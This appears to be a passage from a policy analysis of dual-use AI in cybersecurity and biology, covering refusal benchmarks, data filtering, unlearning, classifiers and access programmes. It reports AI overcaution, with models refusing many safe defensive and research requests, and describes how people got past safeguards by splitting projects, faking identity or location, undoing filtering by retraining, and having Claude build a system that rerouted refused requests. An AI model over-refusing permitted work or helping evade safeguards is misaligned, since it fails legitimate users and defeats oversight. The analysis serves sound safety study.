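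The findings may also be less serious than reported. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that Claude rated 91.5 per cent of flaws high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 per cent of the same flaws. Anthropic has since launched a service that sends its models' findings to projects that ask for them, without human review. The maintainers of curl, a common tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of the 34 published reports they received this way, confirmed six as minor flaws and had yet to assess nine. The 94 per cent confirmation rate in Anthropic's figures therefore may not hold for reports that skip review. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier objects that Anthropic asks for trust instead of releasing the details, and denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding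 flaws.

Organisations fixed their own code much faster than open-source projects did. In three weeks, companies used the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in their own software. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to open-source projects' reliance on volunteers and a slower reporting process. A stronger model would find more flaws, but volunteers would still have to check and release each patch.

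### CyberDualEval

Developers want their public models to help with repairs and refuse to help with attacks. Saebo and colleagues used CyberDualEval to test how well ten models do this. The benchmark has 430 tasks, based on known flaws in real software and on hacking competitions. Each task has three phases. In the first, the model reads the code and explains what is wrong. In the second, it also receives a description of the flaw and writes a proof of concept. In the third, it writes an exploit that achieves an attacker's goal, such as retrieving private information.

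Saebo and colleagues classify every analysis as safe and every exploit as risky. Proofs of concept can be either, so three security experts scored each one from 1 to 4 by how little work would remain to turn it into an attack. A proof of concept scored 1 only shows that the flaw exists, while one scored 4 already does what an attacker wants or needs only trivial changes. Scores of 1 and 2 count as safe, which makes 157 proofs of concept safe and 273 risky.

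Any two experts gave the same score only about half the time, although they fell on the same side of the line in 82 per cent of cases. Still, the scores seem to measure danger. When Saebo and colleagues gave an open-weight DeepSeek model proofs of concept that scored 4, it produced working exploits for 26 of 27 flaws, compared with 15 without them. With proofs of concept that scored 3, the number rose from 14 to 17 of 24.

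Five of the seven closed-weight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, refused every proof of concept and every exploit. In doing so they refused between 28 and 62 per cent of the safe requests. Saebo and colleagues combine the two kinds of error in one measure:

refusal quality = share of safe requests accepted + share of risky requests refused − 1

A perfect model scores 1, and a model that refuses everything scores 0. A rule that accepts every request for analysis and refuses everything else would accept 430 of the 587 safe requests and refuse all 703 risky ones, for a score of 0.73. Astra had the highest score of any model, 0.72, so none did better than this rule, which requires no judgment about the particular request. Over 99 per cent of the closed-weight models' refusals came from their providers' filters rather than the models.

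In 12 cases, two of the older closed-weight models refused only after they had left a working proof of concept or exploit in their files. Adding an innocent explanation to the request, such as a university assignment or a job on a security team, did not help much, because Opus 5.5 then refused more safe requests and GPT-5.6 Terra refused fewer risky ones.

The three open-weight models hardly ever refused. Of the requests whose results Saebo and colleagues could check, the models completed 62 to 68 per cent of the safe ones and 59 to 64 per cent of the risky ones. Refusals by the leading companies' models therefore do little to hinder an attacker who is content with an open-weight model, but they may greatly hinder a defender who relies on the leading models. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, the platform's staff turned to open-weight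 models because leading models had refused to help with critical defensive work.

These results are for models as ordinary customers get them. Vetted defenders can get more help. Under OpenAI's programme for them, Astra completed 92 per cent of requests for a proof of concept, compared with 2.4 per cent without it. The tasks also use known flaws, so good results don't show that open-weight models can match Astra at finding new ones.

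### Who gains more?

One argument that AI favours defenders is that they control the code. A company can test its program before anyone else sees it, using the source code and as many agents as it can afford, while an attacker often has only the finished product. Each repair also removes a flaw for every attacker. Defenders can also remove unneeded features, along with any flaws in them. *Claude flagged 493 issues reducing the attack surface of OSS code* (Constantin, 2026) reports on a trial of this approach in 25 open-source projects and quotes the security researcher Halvar Flake's view that it "reliably works". Anthropic expects a dangerous interim period but hopes that defenders will eventually gain a permanent advantage.

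Those who think AI favours attackers point out that a defender has to close every serious flaw, while an attacker needs only one. Suppose an attacker's model finds five flaws in a program, and there is a 90 per cent chance that defenders have already repaired any given one. If the repairs are independent, the chance that at least one flaw is still open is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41 per cent. Defenders would have to raise the repair rate to 99 per cent to cut that to 5 per cent. Repairs also take time, because someone has to write the patch and then every user has to install it. Until they do, attackers can study the published patch to learn what was wrong with the older version.

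If attackers' and defenders' models find different flaws, defenders can repair thousands without touching those that attackers will use. The overlap now seems to be growing. The number of Glasswing findings marked as duplicates rose from two in September to more than 1,600 in November. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) also reports that different people are finding the same flaws more often. From January 2027, the company will give developers 30 days instead of 90 to fix serious flaws before it publishes them, because it no longer believes that a flaw will stay secret for months.

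The more often attackers and defenders find the same flaws, the more valuable each repair becomes, because it is more likely to remove a flaw that an attacker would have found. Delaying a repair also becomes more dangerous. Companies that can repair and update their own products within days should therefore benefit from better models, while users of neglected or hard-to-update software should be worse off.

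Events in late 2026 are broadly consistent with this. In early November, the head of the NCSC warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents but also described a surge in repairs, with more than a thousand patches to the Linux kernel in a month. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that officials had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. On 24 November, the agency said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

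*UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports the NCSC's finding that the attackers exploited only known weaknesses and that the tools gave them no new abilities. The attackers had combined hacking software built for security testers with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. In terms of the earlier calculation, AI seems to have increased the number of attempts more than each attempt's chance of success. These findings support the argument about slow repairs, but they are not evidence that the skills OpenAI and Anthropic restricted had reached criminals. Keeping those skills from the public could not have prevented attacks that did not need them. However, a "marked rise" is not a figure, and an agency that is looking for AI-assisted attacks will probably recognise more of them.

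Attackers also seem to have made little use of the flaws Anthropic found. By November, VulnCheck had credited Anthropic with finding 442 published flaws and knew of attacks that used only two. VulnCheck takes this as a reason to doubt that the findings are as dangerous as Anthropic suggested. It could also mean that defenders fixed most of the flaws in time, since developers often publish the details only after a patch is ready.

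In December, the NCSC advised exposing less to the internet and installing patches within hours. Operators of critical infrastructure will find patching that quickly especially difficult. Anthropic's new 30-day deadline allows exceptions for their software because some of its flaws take longer to fix.

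## Whether harmful capability can be removed without losing useful capability

OpenAI and Anthropic have handled dangerous cyber skills mainly by limiting who can use them. They would have much less need for such limits if they could build models that were good at biology and programming but bad at making pathogens and exploits. Researchers have tried leaving dangerous material out of the training data and removing the knowledge from trained models. Filtering the data works fairly well for factual knowledge, but there is much less evidence that either method can remove a skill such as hacking.

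### A missing ability and a refusal

Anthropic calls Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 "the same underlying model", so Fable still has the ability to write an exploit even if it refuses to do so.

Testing a helpful-only version of a model, which doesn't refuse harmful requests, shows whether an ability has been removed. The helpful-only version of GPT-6.2 Astra did well on SecureBio's test about evading DNA suppliers' checks, although another variant refused every request. If OpenAI had removed the ability, the helpful-only version would have failed the test.

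*Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, classes attempts at removal as "capability limitation". EleutherAI, a research group that builds open models, argues that a model without dangerous knowledge is unlikely to help an attacker even if it never refuses. But removal takes the ability away from everyone, including vaccine researchers and network defenders.

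### The inseparability argument

There is a simple argument that nobody can remove harmful capability cleanly:

1. Harmful tasks are made up of ordinary skills, such as reading papers, planning and finding faults.
2. Training that makes a model better in general improves those skills.
3. General progress therefore makes models better at harmful tasks, and a developer could prevent this only by giving up the ordinary skills.

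There is good evidence that harmful and useful capabilities usually rise together. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) compared models' general ability with their scores on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. In all three fields, models with more general ability and more training computation had more hazardous knowledge. This correlation describes what happens by default, so it doesn't show what would happen if developers tried to separate the two.

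Anthropic has tried to remove harmful cyber capabilities without losing useful ones. While training Claude Opus 4.7, which was released after Mythos Preview, it experimented with ways to "differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities, ITPro reported. It then withheld cyber-focused training from Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, according to Quartz (2026). Opus 5 still became much better at hacking, which Anthropic attributes to general gains in capability. The results below combine figures from Quartz with figures that onyxdigital's *It was in the system card* took from Anthropic's documentation.

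| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working browser exploits in 250 trials | 22 | 131 | 221 |
| Rate of finding flaws in open-source software | – | 79.4% | 80% |
| Open-source targets fully exploited | – | 4 | 13 |

The sixfold rise in browser exploits from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 is strong evidence for the second premise, because Anthropic had withheld the specialised training from both models. According to The Decoder, AISI has drawn a similar conclusion about the industry, that attack skills increasingly emerge as a by-product of better programming and autonomy.

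The same table has some evidence that harmful and useful capability can be separated. Opus 5 found flaws almost as often as Mythos 5 but exploited far fewer of them, which is roughly the balance a defender would want. The withheld training may not explain the whole difference, since Opus 5 is also a cheaper model. But a general lack of ability does not fully explain it either, since Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* ranks it as the best model on some coding and office-work tests. There is also an exception in biology, where SecureBio's human pathogens score hardly changed across four OpenAI models in seven months. General progress therefore does not raise every hazardous score at the same rate.

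Harmful tasks require ordinary skills, but many also require particular facts, and an attacker without those facts may fail however good the rest of the model's help is. A developer could therefore keep the ordinary skills and remove only the rare facts. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this is feasible for scientific knowledge, because precise facts come from a small share of the training documents. Models learn to find faults, by contrast, from almost all parts of the training data. Hacking also requires fewer rare facts than biological attacks do, since an agent can often read the target's code.

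### Filtering the training data

O'Brien and colleagues ran the most thorough public test of filtering. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. The models were identical except that some learned from filtered data.

The filter used a list of terms drawn from about 24,000 scientific documents on dual-use biology and flagged any training document containing at least two of them. The strong version deleted every flagged document, about 8 per cent of the main training set and 9 per cent of the material used in a final stage. A weaker version sent the final stage's flagged documents to a small classifier and kept those classified as harmless. Filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computation used in training.

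The researchers measured dangerous knowledge with the biology questions from WMDP. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent on these questions, so they dropped the ones that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second format, where the model never saw the options side by side, the filtered models did no better than chance. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

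The claim that filtering removes no useful ability has a significant gap, because O'Brien and colleagues tested harmless biology with school and college questions. They left out virology and medical genetics, which overlap too much with the dangerous material. The models were meant to lack knowledge of six topics, including research on viral vectors, which scientists use in gene therapy. Filtering probably makes the models no less useful to a school biology teacher but much less useful to a virologist.

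Anthropic's own experiment had a smaller effect. For *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent, while scores for general knowledge, code and prose did not fall significantly. Guessing would earn 25 per cent, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing:

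(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 0.33.

When Chen and colleagues made the filter more aggressive, the model lost useful capability mainly in ordinary chemistry and biology. They also found that a classifier can do well on test documents and still make a poor filter. Adding the classifier that had best recognised harmful documents written for testing slightly raised the model's hazardous score, perhaps because real training documents differ from the test ones.

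A filter can be more precise if it removes words and phrases instead of whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested this by trying to remove medical knowledge, a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge, while keeping biology. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and measured how much more computation filtered models needed to predict medical text as well as unfiltered ones. The largest models needed about 30 times as much when documents were deleted and more than 7,000 times as much when individual tokens were deleted. Models trained on token-filtered data scored near chance on medical exams and lost a little ability in biology, but none in other subjects.

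Rathi and Radford found that models trained with medical tokens deleted from their data learned to refuse medical questions about twice as reliably as the unfiltered model, without refusing more non-medical questions. A developer can therefore use removal and refusal together, even though one might expect a model that knows no medicine to be bad at recognising medical questions, and so hard to train to refuse them.

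### Keeping the ability in a detachable part

Filtering forces a developer to choose one set of abilities for all users or pay to train several models. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, propose training one model with detachable modules, each a small extra block of weights assigned to a subject. The virology module, for example, is switched on for every virology paper and learns from it, while the shared weights learn from only about half of these papers. Ordinary text mostly trains the shared weights. After training, the developer can switch off the virology module for the public and leave it on for approved laboratories.

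The researchers tried this with virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialised code. The modular model performed nearly the same as separately filtered models and took about a fifth of the compute to train. It did better than filtering when half the training documents had no subject label, which matters because nobody can label the whole internet correctly. A filter lets unlabelled virology papers through, and the model learns from them. In the modular design, the virology module tends to absorb much of what those papers teach, and the developer can still remove that module.

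The cybersecurity result is less encouraging than it sounds because Roland and colleagues measured how well the model predicts the text of cybersecurity papers. They did not test whether removing the module made the model any worse at finding flaws in a program, and the shared weights had learned from a large collection of ordinary computer code. They acknowledge that no method may be able to separate harmful and useful abilities cleanly if the two overlap substantially.

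### Unlearning

Unlearning happens after training, so a developer could in principle remove a dangerous ability once an evaluation finds it. A common method changes the model's weights until text on the unwanted subject produces scrambled internal activity, while text on other subjects produces nearly the same activity as before.

Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, tested several such methods on harmless facts and on the programming language Perl. They wanted the removal to be selective, to withstand attack and to leave neighbouring skills intact. No method met all three conditions.

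Facts could often still be recovered by changing the form of the question. One pair of models refused all 159 geography questions, such as what a country's capital is. The researchers then had a weaker model suggest candidate answers and asked yes-or-no questions about each one. When the right answer was among the candidates, the models picked it 91 per cent of the time, compared with 96 per cent for an intact model. This shows that the models still contained the facts. The attack gained little in practice, though, because the weaker model's own most common answer was right just as often.

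Perl was harder to remove without side effects. When Proud and Fram edited every layer of the model, the share of Perl problems solved fell slowly at first and then dropped from 46 to 11 per cent in six training steps, which made it very hard to stop at a chosen level. In several runs, damage to another language, Bash, exceeded the permitted limit before enough Perl ability had been removed. Adding Bash examples to the material the model was supposed to retain did not prevent this. Editing a single layer removed Perl ability cleanly in all five runs, but very little retraining then restored at least half of it. For facts about film directors, however, every choice of layers worked cleanly in at least two of five runs.

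They also found that developers can overestimate how much a model has forgotten. Developers often train with precise numbers but release rounded weights, and rounding can erase small changes. In some runs, the loss of Perl knowledge looked two to seven times as large during training as in the saved copy.

In *Where, What, and How to Forget*, Das and Roy (2026) tested a newer method on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. It edits only the parts of the model that seem to produce the unwanted ability. The method interfered little with other abilities and slowed recovery of the removed one, but strong retraining still partly restored it.

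### How long removal lasts

The effects of filtering last much longer than those of unlearning. O'Brien and colleagues retrained their filtered models on the kind of text they had removed, and the models resisted relearning it for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. Earlier post-training safeguards had failed within several hundred steps. Retraining on Wikipedia articles did not restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid the post-training safeguards used for comparison. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, reversing unlearning took a thirteenth as much text as reversing token filtering.

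An attacker may still be able to afford to undo the filtering easily. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that reversing O'Brien and colleagues' filter takes less than $100 of computation. They also filtered viral proteins out of the training data for models that learn from protein sequences instead of sentences. Restoring the largest model's lost performance cost about $80.

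The cost of computing is probably the smallest obstacle for an attacker, who also needs suitable text and enough skill to retrain a model. O'Brien and colleagues point out that WMDP's material and questions cost over $200,000 to produce, and that a truly dangerous collection might be harder to assemble. This argument is reasonable for novices but weaker for a group with a trained biologist, who may already know which papers to collect.

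### Looking up and working out what is missing

A model can use information it never learned if someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that were hard for a non-expert to answer from memory but easy with the abstract of the right paper. Their filtered models did well when given the abstract. An additional safeguard that disrupts the processing of harmful text prevented this, but no combination of defences worked when a model was both retrained and given the abstract.

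O'Brien and colleagues reply that an attacker with a search tool could read the paper without a model. That is true of a single fact in a known paper, but Zhang and colleagues' study of novices suggested that models help partly by finding the right paper, and a filtered model with web access might still do that. Filtering is more useful against know-how scattered over thousands of documents, which a model can absorb in training but a searcher would struggle to collect.

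A capable model might also work out missing knowledge from the training data that remains. No one has tested this properly, because the filtered language models were small, and O'Brien and colleagues did not try to make theirs competitive even with others of its size. The protein experiment hints that it can happen. As Maiwald and colleagues increased the size of their models, the filtered ones still improved 36 per cent as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins. The filtered models' training data included no viral proteins, although it included similar proteins from other organisms. On non-viral proteins, they improved 99 per cent as much.

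All three recent filtering studies found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widens as models grow. This favors filtering, but a filtered model can still improve in absolute terms. Suppose developers increase computation tenfold each year and the slowdown stays fixed. A 30-fold slowdown would then delay a given level of ability by about a year and a half, and a 7,000-fold slowdown by almost four years. The real delay could be longer, since the slowdown grows with scale, or shorter if later training or reasoning supplies what filtering removed.

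Filtering also depends on recognising the documents that teach the unwanted ability. A classifier can look for text about a dangerous subject, but as Rathi and Radford note, some text improves an ability without mentioning the subject. For hacking, such text may include much ordinary code and debugging advice. Opus 5's progress without cyber-focused training is consistent with this, and a filter broad enough to prevent such progress would probably ruin the model's programming ability.

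### Open-weight models

Removing harmful capability matters most for models with public weights, because users can cheaply train away the refusals and the developer can no longer intervene. Missing harmful knowledge is then one of the few protections left, so even a modest obstacle to misuse is worth more than it would be on a hosted model with several other safeguards.

Open-weight models are close behind the frontier. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues put the usual lag at six to twelve months. Maiwald and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that open models may spread the frontier's dual-use capabilities "a few months after their release", but they did not measure the lag. The lag probably differs between skills, so a single figure could mislead.

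The best open-weight models trail hosted models by only months, so a company that removes an ability from its hosted model delays public access to it by only that long, unless the open-weight developers remove it too. Those developers have less reason to do so if their customers include virologists and security researchers.

Outsiders also have little way of knowing which developers filter their data. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (2026) lists data filtering as one of five current safeguard practices. But EleutherAI observed in 2025 that developers who reported filtering did not disclose their methods, how much data they removed or what effect it had. Recent frontier models outscore virologists on virology questions, which suggests that whatever filtering their developers do leaves much of this knowledge in place.

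Modules could give open-weight developers a better option. Roland and colleagues suggest deleting the dual-use modules before publishing the weights and keeping the full model on the developer's own servers for approved users. They have tested the method only on models with up to 5 billion parameters, and do not know whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant.

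## Telling legitimate use from misuse

Virologists need much of the knowledge that data filtering removes, and nobody has shown how to remove hacking skill without damaging a model's ability to program. Developers of the leading models have mostly left these abilities in place and tried to separate legitimate uses from harmful ones. They can restrict topics, judge the content of each request, or check who is asking, but any of these approaches can fail to distinguish a vaccine researcher from an attacker.

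### Topic, request and user

A rule that blocks whole topics is the easiest to apply because nobody has to guess the user's purpose. If a developer blocks virology, an attacker who asks why a virus has stopped growing in culture gets no answer, but neither does a scientist making a live vaccine, who has to grow the pathogen that the vaccine will protect against. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of live vaccines, and adds that the blood-pressure drug captopril came from work on toxic components of snake venom. A topic rule also misses people who leave the topic out of their question.

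A developer could make finer distinctions by judging the content of a request, for example by permitting questions about how a virus causes disease and blocking requests to make it more harmful. But a scientist might want to delete a viral gene to see whether the virus becomes milder. A vaccine developer could use the result to decide which gene to remove, while an attacker could learn from it which gene to keep. Both could make the same request with the same good stated aim of weakening the virus, so its content would not distinguish them.

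Content rules also work less well when someone splits a harmful project into innocent questions. Anthropic's threat report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a procurement manager in Moscow who used Claude to get goods past European trade controls. The manager asked for supplier lists, price quotes and tender documents, all ordinary office work. The purpose became clear only in briefings to a director, which described the scheme as a way to evade the controls.

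A group in northern Yemen split its work on guidance software for rockets and missiles across sessions so that no single session revealed the aim. Claude's safeguards blocked many but not all of the group's requests. After an apparently failed test firing, the group returned within hours to ask Claude what had gone wrong. Answering that question required the same general troubleshooting skill as helping the student with the failed reaction.

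To recognise such a project, a developer has to store many sessions and examine them together. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it began requiring 30 days' retention of all traffic on those models, including business customers' traffic. It has since developed a system that lets companies keep the records on their own cloud infrastructure. By default, the customer's own staff carry out any human review of these records, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. This protects trade secrets but is a weak check on a customer involved in the misuse.

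Identity checks can let a developer give a vaccine researcher unrestricted access, but two people in the same laboratory can have the same degree, employer and clearance and send the same request for different reasons. The government biodefence researcher whom the FBI blamed for the 2001 anthrax letters would have passed most checks. Online identities are also easy to fake. Anthropic found someone posing as a US defence manufacturer while drafting a proposal for a Chinese anti-torpedo weapon. A clean record is not much better evidence, since a team building software for an attack drone swarm had nine accounts and used eight only for ordinary freelance work.

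### The base-rate problem

Most safeguards rely on classifiers, and even a good classifier will mostly flag innocent people if attackers are rare. In an invented example, a model has 10 million sessions, of which 100 are malicious. A classifier catches 95 per cent of the malicious sessions and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of the rest. It raises 95 true alarms and about 50,000 false ones, so roughly one flag in 527 is correct.

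A flag from this classifier is fairly strong evidence, because it multiplies the odds that a session is malicious by 0.95/0.005, or 190. But those odds start at 1 to 99,999, so a flag raises them to only about 1 to 526. If the developer could cut false alarms by 85 per cent without missing any more attackers, one flag in 80 would be right.

| | Original classifier | 85% fewer false alarms |
|---|---|---|
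| True alarms | 95 | 95 |
| False alarms | about 50,000 | about 7,500 |
| Flags that are right | 1 in 527 | 1 in 80 |
| Hours of human review, at ten minutes a flag | about 8,300 | about 1,300 |

For half of its flags to be right, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one innocent session in 105,000. A developer doesn't need that accuracy to send a request to a weaker model, because a mistake does little harm to an innocent user. Closing an account or calling the police would require far better evidence. The harm also depends on whom the classifier flags. The original classifier costs users about $2,600 for each attacker it catches if each false alarm wastes $5 of someone's time, and $2.6 million if each wastes $5,000 of laboratory work.

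An average false-alarm rate can hide this difference. Suppose 50,000 of the innocent sessions are professional biology. A classifier that blocked all of them and no others would have a false-alarm rate of only 0.5 per cent, and most users would never notice the blocking.

Attackers can also try again. Someone with a 5 per cent chance of getting through on each attempt would have a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts. If the developer closed accounts after three flags, an attacker with one account would have only a 14 per cent chance. But that rule would also shut out any virologist whose normal work repeatedly sets off the classifier, and the attacker could open another account.

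### One model with two sets of safeguards

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names. Fable 5 was available to everyone and had classifiers to detect requests involving cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as distillation, which means training another model on large numbers of a model's answers. When a classifier fired, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the system told the user. Anthropic lifted the cybersecurity safeguards on Mythos 5 and offered it only to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers.

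Anthropic reported that fewer than 5 per cent of Fable sessions involved a fallback to Opus. Biologists encountered the fallback far more often, because Fable fell back on most requests about biology or chemistry. Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. It decided this might no longer be enough, because it was worried about well-resourced groups and because its models had become better at real scientific work. Mythos-class models had outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes affect the shell of a virus used in gene therapy, without being trained specifically for the task. The same ability could help someone design a dangerous virus.

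Users soon complained. Constantin reports that the over-blocking became a running joke and that some sessions stopped mid-task. Professional biologists had the strongest grounds for complaint, since the model was close to useless for their work. Anthropic had expected the frustration, but argued that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months.

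In August, Anthropic cut biology fallbacks by about 85 per cent after rewriting the rules for what the classifier allows, consulting experts inside and outside the company, and retraining the classifier on new examples. People could now ask Fable about their lab results and symptoms, and doctors could get more help with clinical work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5.

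The improvement therefore helped patients, students and doctors, whose questions are fairly easy to tell from an attacker's, but did little for researchers whose questions are harder to distinguish. Anthropic later clarified that the 85 per cent reduction applied to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. It also confirmed that requests involving life-science research and development would still go to Opus models.

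A large drop in fallbacks does not show whether the classifier still catches attackers. In the hypothetical example, true alarms make up 95 of about 50,000 flags, so total flags would fall by about 85 per cent whether the new version caught all 95 or none. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally flags harmful and dual-use research, but it gave no detection rate.

### Trusted access and higher-risk accounts

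Even better classifiers cannot separate two identical requests, so Anthropic and OpenAI also use information about the user. Anthropic runs a Cyber Verification Program for security work and a Life Sciences Verification Program for biologists. Members of the life-science programme get Mythos with safeguards designed for professional research, while its other safeguards stay on. Anthropic set up the programme with the US government and had enrolled the first participants when it released Mythos 5.1 in September. At that point, only a set of US organisations had access to Mythos 5.1. Other biologists and chemists could apply for credits and discounts, but Anthropic still limited them to Opus-class models.

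Anthropic relaxed its cybersecurity restrictions for the public as well. Anyone can use Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities, but not to write exploits for them. This change and more precise classifiers reduced interruptions from the cyber safeguards in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, by about 60 per cent per session.

OpenAI planned to extend GPT-6 Astra's restricted cyber abilities from the first testers to members of a programme called Daybreak Blue. But for accounts it assesses as higher risk, OpenAI makes the model refuse a broader range of requests and monitors them using more context. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get round the model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

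Sorting accounts by risk addresses the base-rate problem. Suppose OpenAI could identify a group that made up 1 per cent of sessions but contained half of the malicious ones. In the invented example, that group would have 100,000 sessions, 50 of them malicious. The original classifier would raise about 48 true alarms and 500 false ones there, so about one flag in 12 would be right, compared with one in 527 overall. OpenAI could then use a much stricter classifier on the group without affecting the other 99 per cent of sessions.

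The benefit depends on how well the company can pick the group. OpenAI's announcement gives no criteria for "higher risk". If the criteria included an interest in exploits or a foreign internet address, many honest security researchers would end up in the stricter group, perhaps without knowing it. Trusted access at least requires people to apply, so they know which rules they are under.

### Five cases involving working scientists

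The biology cases in Anthropic's threat report are the most detailed public evidence of how scientists use a model whose developer distrusts them. Anthropic chose them as notable examples, so they are not a sample of typical use. It withheld the names of people, institutions and countries.

| Work | What the safeguards did |
|---|---|
| Grant application to make chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity | Blocked the requests |
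| Planning research on how bird flu adapts to mammals | Confined the work to two of Anthropic's weakest models |
| Grant application on how orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, evade immunity | Did not block it; Opus 5 drafted it in about an hour |
| Database of venom molecules, and software to optimise them for painkillers and other drugs | Mostly did not block it |
| Computational redesign of toxins for a national research programme | Mostly did not block it |

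All the users were working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm. It found the chikungunya application worrying because the work was planned for a military research institute. In the toxin case, it noted that the researcher had told Claude to keep descriptions of the agents vague in progress reports. In all five cases, the users had evaded Anthropic's block on their region, and Anthropic banned their accounts.

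Hiding one's location is poor evidence of misuse. Anthropic does not serve some regions, so a cancer researcher there would need a false location to use Claude, just as a weapons developer would. Vague progress reports are slightly better evidence, although scientists also keep details from rivals. A military affiliation does not settle the question either, because military institutes also carry out vaccine research. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of which were ordinary civilian science.

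Some people have drawn stronger conclusions than the evidence supports. *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (Volz) quotes Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense, calling the users "state-sponsored biological weapons developers". Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, was more careful about the chikungunya work: "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised."

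The safeguards worked best in the cases Anthropic had designed them for. They limited the bird flu researcher to Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which gave mainly clerical help with data analysis and planning. They let through most of the toxin and venom work because Anthropic had built the classifier to keep novices away from known weapons, not to stop experts from studying new molecules. They also let through the orthopoxvirus application because its goal was to weaken the virus.

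The chikungunya researchers were customers of a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude. Its developer arranged for other companies' more permissive models to answer the requests that Claude would refuse. Claude wrote much of the code for this because the developer presented the task as a way to reduce excessive refusals. The explanation was plausible because such refusals are a real problem for honest biologists. Anthropic banned the accounts in May, but the operator returned within days.

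### What credentials can establish

These users were scientists, so a credential check would have helped Anthropic refuse them only if it also considered their country or institution. Credential checks are much better at keeping out the untrained attackers Anthropic built its original biology safeguards to stop. Someone with no laboratory or employer will find it hard to pass as a virologist. Excluding novices matters a great deal if there are enough of them to make up a large part of the total risk.

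A credential mainly provides accountability when the potential misuser is a trained scientist. Investigators can find a verified user later, and that user has an employer and a reputation to lose. This may deter an individual acting alone, but it will not deter a scientist whose government has ordered the work. A verified scientist can also share an account, and the orthopoxvirus application came through a reseller whose account served more than a dozen unrelated customers.

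Even a scientist's honest account of their work may be wrong about its purpose. Anthropic cites the Soviet programme Biopreparat, which employed thousands of researchers on biological weapons. Most thought they were doing basic or defensive research, because nobody had told them the overall goal. If asked, most would have sincerely denied any intention to build a weapon. In such a programme, the people who do intend to build one may never use the model.

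Even without establishing a user's intent, a developer can confirm where the user works and whether that institution has approved the project, and it can compare later requests with the approved plan. Questions about releasing a virus, for example, would not fit a plan to study how it causes disease. Vetting projects this way would restore some of the features that make research oversight workable: a named organism, a planned experiment and a reviewer who understands both. But it would be slow and would depend on the honesty of institutions that the developer cannot inspect.

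The conventional-weapons cases suggest how much more a whole project can reveal. The drone developers used a fixed point in Ukraine's Donetsk region as their demonstration target, and their software included people as a target class. The biology cases contain no comparable evidence. Anthropic had enough evidence to justify withholding its strongest models from the users in those cases, since a mistake would only make their work somewhat slower and less convenient, but not enough to accuse them of developing weapons.

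### The June 2026 directive

Governments can also restrict access by nationality. On 12 June 2026, three days after the launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national's access to both models, inside or outside the United States. The order covered Anthropic's foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model.

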